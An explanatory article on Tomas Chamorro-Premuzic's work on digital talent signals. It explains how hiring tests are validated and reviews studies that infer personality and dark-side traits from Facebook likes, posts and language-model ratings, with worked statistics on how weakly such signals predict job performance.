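# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on AI in hiring, talent assessment and digital footprints

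## Chamorro-Premuzic and the testing of job candidates

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an organizational psychologist who studies how people differ at work and how employers can measure those differences. Born in Buenos Aires, he made his academic career in London and is now professor of business psychology at University College London and at Columbia University in New York. Since the mid-2010s he has written about using machine learning to judge people's personality and potential from the records they leave when they use phones, websites and social networks. He supports the idea but has also criticized AI's effects on hiring, as in his January 2026 Harvard Business Review article, *AI Has Made Hiring Worse—But It Can Still Help*.

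Chamorro-Premuzic's main statement on testing job candidates is *New Talent Signals* (2016), an article for fellow psychologists that he wrote with Winsborough and two other colleagues. A talent signal is any indicator from which an employer infers how well someone will work, such as a degree, an interview answer or a test score. The new signals come from nontraditional sources, mostly digital. The four psychologists were fairly confident that personality can be inferred from digital records. They conceded that the new tools were not yet as valid as the old ones, and they thought that ethics and the law might eventually keep employers from using them.

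### Career and commercial interests

Alongside his university posts, Chamorro-Premuzic has worked since the early 2010s for companies that sell assessments or advice about people. He spent two years as head of research at Hogan Assessment Systems, a publisher of personality tests in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and became its chief executive in 2015. ManpowerGroup (2018), one of the world's largest staffing firms, hired him from Hogan as chief talent scientist, and he later became its chief innovation officer. Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), which recruits and advises senior executives, named him its first chief science officer in November 2025. Some biographies, including the one at the business school IMD, still list him at ManpowerGroup. He also co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells personality assessments, and MyTrudy, a testing platform for job seekers.

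These jobs overlap. While he ran Hogan, he helped to create the leadership model that Russell Reynolds uses. He told Martha Clemont Rochford, in an interview for the executive search trade association's magazine, that he is now building a system at Russell Reynolds, based on OpenAI's technology, to pool what the firm's consultants know about leaders.

Chamorro-Premuzic has a financial stake in employers' use of assessments, and he has said so in print. He and his colleagues described test publishers as "arms merchants in the war for talent" and counted themselves among the suppliers. (The "war for talent" is the consultancy McKinsey's phrase for the competition over able staff.) Three of the four listed Hogan as an affiliation. In 2016 that stake lay mostly with established questionnaires, which cheap digital tools threatened to undercut, so a verdict that the new tools were unproven suited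 Hogan, though it may still have been right. His later ventures put him on both sides of this competition, and he does not always promote the product. In a 2024 interview in The Week, *'Human expert augmented by AI is the best hiring formula'*, he said that personality testing had seen only cosmetic changes in fifty years.

### How psychologists judge a hiring test

A test is worth using only if it gives roughly the same result when repeated. Psychologists call this reliability, which a U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers defines as how dependably or consistently a test measures a characteristic. Scores vary because people are tired or anxious, the room is noisy, or two raters judge the same answer differently. Researchers measure reliability by giving people the same test twice, comparing raters, or checking whether answers to questions within a test are consistent. The result is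 a coefficient between 0 and 1. According to the guide, 0.90 and above is excellent, and a test below 0.70 may have limited use. The guide also expresses reliability as a margin of error. If a test's standard error is 2 points, a candidate who scores 91 probably has a true score between 89 and 93.

Validity matters more than reliability, since a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy every morning is still reliable. Three kinds of validity recur in the argument over digital hiring tools.

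Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its publisher claims it measures. The Department of Labor gives the example of a bank that wants to test applicants for "numerical aptitude". Nobody can observe an aptitude directly, so the bank has to show that the test measures it and that the aptitude is associated with success in the job.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, usually job performance. To measure it, an employer tests applicants and later compares their scores with how they performed in the job. Many employers take a shortcut by testing current staff and comparing the scores with their current performance. Psychologists call this concurrent validity. It is weaker evidence about applicants because they have a job at stake when they answer.

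Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves on the predictions of existing ones. Suppose a firm's current test correlates 0.30 with performance and a new tool correlates 0.20. If the two are uncorrelated, the best combination of them correlates 0.36 with performance. If they correlate 0.67 with each other, the best combination stays at 0.30. A vendor can therefore report a genuine correlation for a tool that would not improve the firm's predictions.

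The correlation, written *r*, runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction), and is negative when high scores go with poor performance. The Department of Labor notes that validity coefficients rarely exceed 0.40, because success at work depends on many things, and that 0.21 to 0.35 is typical for a single test. These numbers are easier to understand as proportions. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of above-average scorers who are also above-average workers is one half plus arcsin(*r*)/π. The table gives this share and a second calculation for an employer who hires the top fifth of scorers.

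| Correlation with performance | Reading by the U.S. Department of Labor | Above-average scorers who prove above-average workers | Expected standing of a hire from the top fifth, among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlikely to be useful | 50% | 50th percentile |
| 0.2 | depends on circumstances | 56% | 61st percentile |
| 0.3 | likely to be useful | 60% | 66th percentile |
| 0.4 | very beneficial | 63% | 71st percentile |

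Even at a correlation of 0.4, 37 of every 100 people with above-average scores do below-average work. That is not much better than a coin toss for a single candidate, but it is a real gain for an employer who hires thousands. Chamorro-Premuzic makes the same distinction. He told Rochford that a ManpowerGroup client might need 50,000 candidates in two weeks and could tolerate many individual mistakes, whereas a board choosing a chief executive could not.

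Researchers disagree about how high the established tests score on this scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the relationships between the tests and job performance are considerably weaker than psychologists had thought. Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, reported a similar reduction for intelligence tests.

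### The Big Five and the dark side

Most research on digital records and personality uses the Big Five, or five-factor model, which describes a person by five broad traits. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness is self-discipline and order, and extraversion is sociability and energy. Agreeableness is warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, is a proneness to worry and low mood. Each trait is a matter of degree, so a profile places a person on five scales rather than assigning them a type.

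Psychologists have long disagreed about whether five traits are enough for hiring. Judge and colleagues (2013) counted more than ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) on the broad traits and job performance, and were surprised that the debate had continued despite them. They quote two other psychologists, Hough and Oswald, who object that the model is often too broad to predict behavior at work. For instance, conscientiousness includes both tidiness and the drive to achieve, and perhaps only the drive helps in a sales job.

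The Big Five describe ordinary personality, while Hogan's best-known addition covers dark-side traits, which are tendencies, such as excessive boldness or distrust, that can damage a person's work and relationships. The psychologists Robert and Joyce Hogan built a questionnaire, the Hogan Development Survey, to measure eleven of these traits. Chamorro-Premuzic explained it to managers in *Could Your Personality Derail Your Career?*, a 2017 Harvard Business Review article that ManpowerGroup later republished. In the article, he disclosed that he was affiliated with the company that licenses the test. He sorts the traits into three clusters. Distancing traits, such as moodiness and cynicism, push people away. Seductive traits, such as boldness and a love of risk, draw people in but then lead the person who has them to overreach. Ingratiating traits make people diligent and dutiful subordinates,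 but as bosses they may micromanage or give way too easily.

According to the article, most people show at least three of the traits, and about 40 percent score high enough on one or two to put their careers at risk. Those figures come from people who took the test, and the test's publisher gains if many people turn out to need it. The article also cites a meta-analysis of 4,372 employees in 256 jobs, which found that distancing traits were consistently harmful but seductive ones sometimes helped. Attention-seeking leaders, for example, got better ratings from their bosses. Chamorro-Premuzic concludes that a moderate score is usually best. A plain correlation can therefore mislead anyone validating such a test, because it measures only how steadily performance rises or falls with a trait. If performance peaks at moderate scores, the correlation can be near zero even for a trait that matters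 a good deal.

### What counts as talent

All of this assumes some idea of what the employer is looking for. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues offer four rules of thumb for telling more talented employees from less talented ones.

1. *The vital few.* About 20 percent of employees account for about 80 percent of output, and the talented are that 20 percent.
2. *Maximum performance.* People are as talented as the best they can do.
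3. *Effortless performance.* Talent is performance minus effort, so that of two equally motivated people the more talented one does better.
4. *Personality in the right place.* People perform at a higher level when their skills and dispositions match the job.

Their illustration is the footballer Lionel Messi, who at Barcelona satisfied all four: he had a hand in most of the team's decisive goals in some seasons, his best was better than anyone else's, and he was not known for training especially hard. With Argentina's national team, they noted, he had struggled to show the same form, and they put this down to fit. (Six years later he captained Argentina to the World Cup, so fit can evidently change.)

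The rules are harder to reconcile than the example suggests. Taken literally, the 80/20 rule makes the average member of the vital few sixteen times as productive as the average colleague, which would make even a weak predictor of talent valuable, but the article offers it as a heuristic, not a measurement of any workforce. The rule also identifies talent only after people have produced their output, whereas a recruiter needs to identify it beforehand. Effort is hard to observe in an applicant. And if talent depends on the fit between a person and a job, no single score can measure it for every employer.

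The more practical part of the account for hiring is a list of three qualities, abbreviated RAW. Talented people are *rewarding* to deal with, meaning likable, emotionally stable and socially skilled. They are *able*, meaning that their intelligence, experience and expertise help them learn faster and solve problems better. And they are *willing* to work hard, which covers ambition and conscientiousness. The scheme goes back to *Employability and Career Success*, a 2013 article in which Hogan, Chamorro-Premuzic and Kaiser discussed why some people find and keep jobs more easily than others and stressed that employers prize social skills. Hogan Assessments turned the scheme into a product by developing test scales for each quality, and reported that the scales worked adequately.

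Few psychologists would deny that intelligence, social skill and motivation help a career, but Daniell Study observed in a 2018 thesis that researchers had rarely tested models combining all three as a whole. Chamorro-Premuzic has since continued to use the same factors. In describing leadership potential to Rochford, he assigned 20 or 30 percent to past experience, 20 to cognitive capacity, 20 to drive and 40 to people skills. These weights are an experienced practitioner's estimates, and he cited no study for them.

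Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues partly acknowledge a problem with giving weight to likability. They find it unsurprising that pleasant people pass for talented, since an employee's direct manager largely determines his or her career. But researchers also commonly use managers' ratings to measure job performance, so a test of charm could show good predictive validity because it predicts whom managers like. Chamorro-Premuzic made the point more sharply to The Week, saying that an AI trained to predict who gets promoted may pick confident manipulators over competent workers.

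### What to assess and how to assess it

Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues divide talent identification into two questions. The "what" question is which qualities make up talent, and their answer is RAW. The "how" question is which methods can measure those qualities, such as interviews, questionnaires or the analysis of someone's Facebook page. They put "what" first because they see no point in accurately measuring the wrong qualities.

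Psychologists routinely distinguish constructs (the qualities) from methods, and *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023) restates the distinction. People often confuse the two when they ask whether interviews are valid. That question has no single answer, because one interview may test technical knowledge and another sociability. The same is true of asking whether AI is valid, and Chamorro-Premuzic told The Week that it is more useful to ask about the particular data, such as voice, video or language.

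The article's main criticism of digital tools is that nearly all the inventiveness has gone into "how". Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues see the new methods largely as old ones with better technology. The video interview is based on the ordinary interview, and the LinkedIn profile on the résumé and the letter of recommendation.

They are less settled on whether this matters. At one point they hold that understanding behavior is as important as predicting it, and that a good test explains why a candidate is likely to act in a certain way. A few pages later, they are "not at all worried" that the new tools ignore personality theory, since blind trial and error has often produced useful results. By 2024 Chamorro-Premuzic was emphasizing prediction. He told The Week that an assessment is valid if its scores predict performance, whether or not the candidate answered honestly. He reasons that a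 candidate who knows to profess a love of teamwork has shown a social skill that the job will also require. That is a fair defense of predictive validity, but it gives up some construct validity, because a scale sold as a measure of cooperativeness may then be measuring tact.

In 2016, even the more careful collectors of online data still borrowed the traits they measured from earlier work. They had shown that digital records could predict aspects of the Big Five, a personality model that Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues said was at least 65 years old.

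## Inferring personality from digital footprints

People leave a record of likes, posts, photos, calls and locations when they use phones, websites and social networks. Researchers call this record a digital footprint. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues sort the new assessment tools into four families and pair each with the older methods it updates.

| New tools | Older counterpart | Target qualities |
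|---|---|---|
| Digital interviews and voice profiling | Job interviews | Expertise, social skills, motivation, intelligence |
| Social media analytics | Self-report questionnaires | Big Five traits and values |
| Internal workplace data | Biodata (facts about a person's history) and supervisors' ratings | Past and current performance |
| Games | Intelligence tests, situational judgment tests, self-report questionnaires | Intelligence, job knowledge, Big Five or minor traits |

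In a digital interview, candidates answer prerecorded questions by webcam, so everyone gets the same questions and managers can watch the answers when it suits them. Voice profiling software compares a candidate's speech patterns with a model voice derived from high-performing employees, and the employer drops candidates who do not match. Internal workplace data include sales records and, in research at MIT, logs from badges that recorded how often employees talked and took turns. The company Knack claims to measure several talents through puzzle games that people play on their phones.

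The pairings show an employer which established method each new tool has to compete with, but they can also make the tools seem better supported than they are. An interviewer listens to what a candidate says, while a voice profiler scores how the candidate sounds, so evidence that interviews work doesn't show that voice profiling does. Social media analytics differ even more from questionnaires, their counterpart. Psychologists write each questionnaire item to measure a trait, but Facebook's Like button wasn't designed for that purpose, so researchers have to discover what each like indicates.

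### From likes to a trait score

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) inferred personality from the digital footprints of 58,466 American volunteers. The volunteers used myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave people psychological tests and let them donate their profile data to research. The method has five steps.

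1. *Collect likes and test scores from the same people.* The volunteers had 170 likes each on average, and 54,373 of them had Big Five scores from a 20-item questionnaire.
2. *Put the likes in a table.* Each person has a row, and each of 55,814 likable things has a column. A cell holds 1 if the person liked the thing and 0 otherwise. More than 99 percent of the cells hold 0.
3. *Reduce the data.* A technique called singular value decomposition replaces the thousands of columns with 100 components. Each component is a weighted mixture of likes that tend to go together, as likes for several science pages might.
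4. *Fit a model.* Linear regression finds the weights that best turn a person's components into a trait score: extraversion = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The C's are the person's scores on the components, and the regression estimates α and the β's from the data.
5. *Test the model on people it has not seen.* The researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test.

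Without the last step, the model could look accurate merely because it had absorbed the quirks of its own sample.

The predictions correlated 0.43 with questionnaire scores for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. The correlation for intelligence was 0.39. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means likes and test scores share 16 percent of their variance (0.40 squared).

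Kosinski and colleagues offered a more favorable comparison, with the reliability of the openness questionnaire itself. When people took it twice, their scores correlated only 0.50, so the likes were roughly as informative as the test. This also counts against the test, since 0.50 is well below the Department of Labor's 0.70 mark for reliability.

The same approach works for text, with words and phrases in place of likes. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues report that neurotic bloggers use words such as "awful," "horrible" and "depressing," while extraverts write about "bars," "drinks" and "Miami." Extraverts also use more words in total and fewer long ones. Researchers at MIT used the frequency, length and location of phone calls to produce what Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues call fairly accurate descriptions of the callers' personalities. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the correlations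 for call data are about as large as those for likes.

### Curly fries

Some of the links between likes and test scores are easy to understand. People with high intelligence scores tended to like science, Mozart and the *Godfather* films. They also tended to like curly fries. That like was among the best predictors of high intelligence in the 2013 study, although Kosinski and colleagues could see no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence.

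Any single like on the list could be linked to intelligence only by chance. Only 1,350 of the volunteers had taken the intelligence test, and the researchers searched tens of thousands of likes. Even if none of those likes were related to intelligence, a search that accepted one-in-a-thousand coincidences could turn up dozens of them. The overall correlation of 0.39 held up in people the model had not seen, so likes as a whole do carry information about intelligence.

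After the press reported the finding, more people liked curly fries, which presumably made the like a weaker sign of intelligence. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues take this as a warning that a talent signal may fade or may not carry over to new settings. But they also see an advantage over questionnaires, whose scoring keys are fixed. They argue that machine-learning algorithms can correct themselves in real time, so they would stop counting the like as a sign of intelligence once too many unintelligent people liked curly fries.

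That is true only if someone keeps testing people. Suppose 100 people with an average IQ of 110 like curly fries, and publicity brings in 900 more with an average of 100. The average among all 1,000 falls to 101, and the signal almost vanishes. No one can see this drop from the likes alone, because a new fan's click looks the same as an old fan's. Until some of the newcomers take an intelligence test and the developers refit the model, it will keep predicting higher intelligence for everyone who likes curly fries. Software could detect the sudden surge and ignore the like, which would remove a stale signal but would not show what the like now indicates about intelligence.

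Likes arrive continuously and are free to collect, whereas test scores require people willing to take a test. An employer who wants to predict job performance has to wait even longer for data, until new hires have worked long enough to be judged. The model in the 2013 study was fitted once, with no mechanism for correcting it later. But an applicant who learned which pages mark a strong candidate could like them all in a few minutes.

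### Computers, friends and ourselves

The best-known evidence that computers are good judges of personality is Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's 2015 paper, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They studied 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from the volunteers' Facebook likes correlated 0.56 with their questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends.

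The University of Cambridge news release *Facebook's Infection* describes how the comparison worked. Friends or relatives rated the volunteers on a 10-item questionnaire; 17,622 volunteers had one judge and 14,410 had two. The computer needed 10 likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

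The comparison somewhat favored the computer. The researchers had fitted its model to self-reports, so it had learned from thousands of examples how people with particular likes fill in the questionnaire. The friends had no such training and answered only ten questions. But the researchers found that the friends' accuracy was about average compared with decades of earlier studies, so unusually poor judgment by these friends does not explain the computer's win.

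Ryne Sherman, one of the four psychologists who wrote *New Talent Signals*, reviewed the study comparing computers with friends before it was published and thought the press had oversold it. One of the three objections Sherman (2018) raised in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a post on Hogan's blog, was that the computer's advantage is small. He estimated that if you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends will agree 74.5 percent of the time and the computer 78 percent. (The bell-curve formula used earlier for hiring tests gives lower figures, 66 and 69 percent, but a similar gap.) He also noted that friends and computers pick up different things. Friends' judgments still correlated 0.42 with self-reports after the researchers controlled for the computer's, and the computer's correlated 0.38 after they controlled for the friends'. An employer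 who had both would therefore know more than an employer who had only one.

His third objection is more fundamental. People describe themselves both when they like a page and when they fill in a questionnaire, and the study showed that these self-descriptions agree. Sherman was more interested in how well likes predict a person's reputation, meaning how other people see them, and he thought the study's data showed a pretty weak link. His employer sells questionnaires, but the objection holds regardless.

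Chamorro-Premuzic goes further and, according to The Week, often cites studies showing that AI estimates our personality more accurately than our friends or we ourselves do. Youyou and colleagues support the claim about friends, within the limits above. Their figure of 0.56 cannot support the claim about ourselves, because it measures accuracy against the volunteers' own answers. By that measure, a computer could at best equal the volunteers.

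Researchers can show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves only by testing it against something other than the questionnaire. Youyou and colleagues used the trait scores to predict substance use, political attitudes, physical health and other life outcomes, and for some of these the computer's scores predicted better than the volunteers' own. This is the best evidence for Chamorro-Premuzic's claim, but it has another explanation. The computer calculates its trait scores from likes, and some likes are directly about the outcome. Someone who likes Barack Obama's page, for example, is more likely to be a Democrat. Such information can make an "openness" score better at predicting political attitudes without making it a better measure of openness.

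In the same interview, Chamorro-Premuzic was more cautious. He said that the best AI is more accurate than most humans, and that average AI is about as accurate as a competent human. He added that AI has so far improved the cost and speed of assessment more than its accuracy.

### Curated profiles

Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues call it naive to look up candidates online in the hope of finding the real person behind the résumé, as employers often do. People polish their online profiles much as they polish their résumés, choosing which photos, achievements and opinions to display. The researchers see the profile's advantage as the much wider range of behavior it offers to examine.

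They cite a 2010 study by Back and colleagues for this polishing, but its title suggests the opposite: *Facebook profiles reflect actual personality, not self-idealization*. Other research also suggests that polishing does not hide everything. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* cites a study in which people accurately judged the openness and conscientiousness of Facebook users from their profiles.

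Curated profiles can still reveal personality, because what people choose to show off is characteristic of them. But if people present the same flattering picture on Facebook and in a questionnaire, the two will agree closely even where both are wrong, and researchers who compare them will count that agreement as accuracy. Phone records are less prone to this problem, because few people choose when to call based on the impression it will make.

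The setting also matters, because the myPersonality volunteers took tests out of interest and got feedback on their results. They had little reason to arrange their likes for a recruiter, unlike applicants who know that employers are looking. Chamorro-Premuzic could defend polished profiles as a sign of social skill, as he does polished questionnaire answers, but he would then have to give up the claim that profiles reveal what a candidate is really like.

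### Dark-side traits in status updates

In 2018 Chamorro-Premuzic, Akhtar and other colleagues published a study of whether Facebook status updates reveal dark-side traits. He described it for managers in *Scraping the dark side of personality online*, in HR Magazine. More than 50,000 Facebook users took psychological tests and let the researchers run machine-learning algorithms on their updates. The researchers used Hogan's model of the dark side and found significant links between the updates and three main traits.

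- *Excitable* people, who have unpredictable moods, wrote negative and irritable updates and seldom mentioned leisure.
- *Bold* people, whom the article also calls narcissistic, wrote about themselves, bragged about their successes and sounded certain.
- *Dutiful* people, who are too eager to please, wrote warmly about friends and family and hedged their opinions.

These patterns are plausible and, unlike the curly fries finding, easy to explain, but it is harder to tell how strong they are. In a sample of 50,000, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant. The article gives no correlations, only that they were slightly lower than the correlation between people's test scores and ratings by peers. Chamorro-Premuzic concludes that algorithms approach the accuracy of trained humans, but how impressive that is depends on the peers' accuracy, which varies a good deal between studies.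 The article also describes results for only three of Hogan's eleven traits.

It presents earlier research as confined to the bright side of personality, but *The Dark Side of Facebook* (2014) had already reported that the updates of 304 Facebook users predicted psychopathy and narcissism.

More recent work is less encouraging. For *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues gave questionnaires to 114 Reddit users and analyzed nearly 57,000 of their comments. Sadistic and psychopathic tendencies were associated with openly toxic language, but other dark traits showed in subtler ways. When the researchers used existing formulas to estimate dark traits from text, the estimates matched the questionnaire scores poorly. They also concluded from earlier research that there was little evidence anyone can reliably infer dark traits from online discussions.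 Their sample was much smaller than the Facebook study's, and they tested simple formulas, whereas Chamorro-Premuzic's team had trained a model, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But an employer could not assume that a method developed on Facebook would work on another site.

### Language models

Before language models, researchers had to train a separate model on thousands of people whose test scores they knew. These models were moderately accurate. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes two meta-analyses of such work. Azucar and colleagues found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and Marengo and Montag (2020) found about 0.3 overall. The 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues reported is well above these averages. This may be partly because they used a long questionnaire, since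 a more reliable measure allows a higher correlation.

A language model can rate personality from a text without being trained for that task. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, took the 200 most recent status updates of each of 1,000 myPersonality users. They gave the updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, and averaged the ratings. The correlation with self-reports was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. An earlier model trained specifically for the task had reached 0.37.

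Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of these users. The friends' ratings correlated 0.30 with the users' own and about 0.27 with those of the language models. On this evidence, GPT-4's ratings were about as accurate as the friends', but with only 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.50. For conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' own. Both may have reflected a reputation that the users did not recognize, or both may have been based on the same misleading cues, and self-reports cannot distinguish between these explanations.

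The models also had systematic biases. They rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves. They scored women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the questionnaires showed no significant difference on those traits.

Later results vary with the setting. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Piastra and Catellani obtained correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text with ChatGPT-4. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews studies with a wider range of results. In one, the average correlation reached about 0.45 in a setting designed for assessment and was lowest when the model acted as an ordinary assistant. Another found mostly null or negative correlations, with only agreeableness reaching 0.25.

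In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a myPersonality user's posts and had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. They compared the errors with those of two baselines that used no posts. One was the same model's default answers, and the other drew on the population's typical scores. Giving the models posts did not consistently reduce their errors, and neither did giving them more posts.

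This result is consistent with Peters and Matz because the two studies measured different things. A correlation measures whether a model ranks people in roughly the right order, while an error measures how far each score is from the truth. A predictor that correlates 0.3 with a trait can reduce the typical error by at most about 5 percent compared with guessing the average for everyone, because the remaining error is √(1 − *r*²) of the original. Even at 0.56, the reduction is only 17 percent. A model that also scores everyone too high or too low can easily have larger errors than the average guess, yet still rank people better than chance.

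Language models have made inferring personality from text much cheaper and easier, but not clearly more accurate. So far, the published correlations for language models reading ordinary text mostly fall between 0.25 and 0.45, about the same as for earlier models trained on likes and posts. The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate on the same posts.

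Di Cursi and colleagues also found that the models were most accurate for people near the middle of a trait's scale. For people at the extremes, the models often gave scores close to the average, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Recruiters need accurate scores at the extremes if they are looking for exceptional conscientiousness or trying to screen out extreme boldness.

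## Whether digital signals predict job performance

An employer who judges a candidate's personality correctly still doesn't know how well the candidate will work. Suppose a digital footprint correlates 0.4 with a trait, the trait correlates 0.2 with job performance, and nothing else connects the footprint with performance. The footprint then correlates only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with performance. Of 100 people with above-average footprint scores, about 53 would be above-average workers, compared with 50 if the people were chosen at random.

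Published figures give similar results. Kosinski and colleagues measured how well Facebook likes predict several qualities. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the average correlation between each of these qualities and job performance, with an older and a newer figure for intelligence. Multiplying the two correlations gives the last column.

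| Quality | Correlation of likes with the quality | Correlation of the quality with performance | Implied correlation of likes with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | about 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Likes reveal openness better than other personality traits, but openness matters least for job performance. Multiplying the correlation between likes and a trait by the correlation between that trait and job performance gives only a rough estimate, because the two correlations come from studies of different people using different tests.

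They also assume that the footprint predicts performance only through the trait, which may be wrong. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues cite Evolv, a company that analyzed personnel data, which found that people who applied for jobs using Firefox or Chrome stayed longer and performed better than those who used Internet Explorer or Safari. Evolv guessed that installing a browser takes initiative, but an employer could use the signal without knowing the reason.

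Correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 are mathematically compatible with any correlation between footprint and performance from −0.82 to 0.98. Studies of trait inference therefore cannot show whether footprints predict performance. To find out, researchers have to score applicants' footprints and later check how the applicants do in the job.

### Adding weak signals together

Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues expected many of the new signals to be weak, but argued that weak or noisy signals might still add up to a useful prediction. They admitted that nobody knew whether, for instance, likes, voice profiles and biographical data predict job performance better together than separately. They also said the new tools would remain "bright, shiny objects" until peer-reviewed research showed their incremental validity over the old ones.

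A single formula covers both claims. If an old test correlates r₁ with performance, a new signal correlates r₂, and the two correlate r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted combination correlates R with performance, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Suppose an existing test correlates 0.4 with job performance and a new digital signal correlates 0.2. If the test and the signal are uncorrelated with each other, R² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so using both raises the correlation with performance (R) from 0.40 to 0.45. This gain is modest, since about 65 of every 100 above-average scorers would turn out to be above-average workers, up from 63. If the test and the signal correlate 0.5 with each other, R² = (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.16, and R stays at 0.40. The signal still predicts performance on its own, but it adds nothing to the prediction from the test score.

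The same reasoning applies to many weak signals. Sixteen signals that each correlate 0.1 with performance, but are uncorrelated with one another, would have a combined correlation of 0.40 with performance, which matches a very good test. If the signals correlate 0.3 with one another, the combined correlation is only 0.17, and adding more such signals would not raise it above about 0.18. Likes, posts and photos from the same profile probably overlap in this way, because they express the same person's tastes. An employer would do better to combine sources that have little in common. In practice, the gain would be smaller than calculated, because developers have to estimate each signal's weight from limited data.

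Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues expected that if the signals were not additive, subsets of them would predict more specific kinds of performance. That is possible, but it means they were optimistic about the tools regardless of the results of research on additivity. They also demanded incremental validity, which is a stricter test because a tool can fail it.

In a January 2017 article for HR Magazine, which Hogan Assessments republished, Chamorro-Premuzic wrote that there was no evidence that people's online data predicted behavior at work better than established methods did. He added that most game-based assessments were less valid than traditional tests of the same type and cost much more.

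### How good the old methods are

A new tool's incremental validity depends on how well existing methods already predict job performance. For more than two decades, psychologists took their validity estimates for those methods largely from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues concluded that many such estimates were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

The error came from a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary little, and the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this with the formula U·r / √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²), where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36.

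The formula is sound, but researchers had applied it too widely. They took U from studies that tested applicants and then followed those who got the job, where the restriction can be large. But about 80 percent of the studies they corrected had tested current employees, whom firms had almost never hired based on that test. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, so they needed little correction.

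| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical data, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the new figures may be too low, because Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they had no sound basis for estimating it. Validity also varies a good deal between settings. Structured interviews had the highest average validity, but in about one setting in ten their validity is probably below 0.18.

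The revision helps the new tools less than the lower figures for individual older methods suggest, because employers usually combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of five common ones, and the revision lowered the average only from 0.51 to 0.47. Adding an uncorrelated signal with a validity of 0.08 to a combination at 0.47 would raise it to 0.48. Sackett and colleagues also noted that many readers wanted figures for games, recorded video interviews and automated text scoring, and they hoped there would soon be enough studies to provide them.

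### Prediction without understanding

Several psychologists replied to *New Talent Signals* in the same issue of the journal. The harshest reply was *Are We on the Same Wavelength?* by Church, who worked at PepsiCo, and Silzer, a consultant. They thought the profession was far from ready to use these tools, let alone recommend them. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues had called the tools' lack of proven validity important but "possibly irrelevant," since employers were adopting them anyway. This reminded Church and Silzer of lemmings going off a cliff. They wanted academics to study the tools and practitioners to guard against their misuse in the meantime.

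They also thought the article started at the wrong end, with the technology. An employer should first identify a problem, then work out which qualities matter, and only then choose a way to measure them. A link between curly fries and intelligence was to them an intriguing fact with no practical use, because it would stop working once employees heard about it. They had no objection to digital tools as such. PepsiCo itself used an online simulation of a new chief executive's day. (They also recommended their own model of leadership potential, so Hogan's psychologists were not the only ones in the debate with a framework to promote.)

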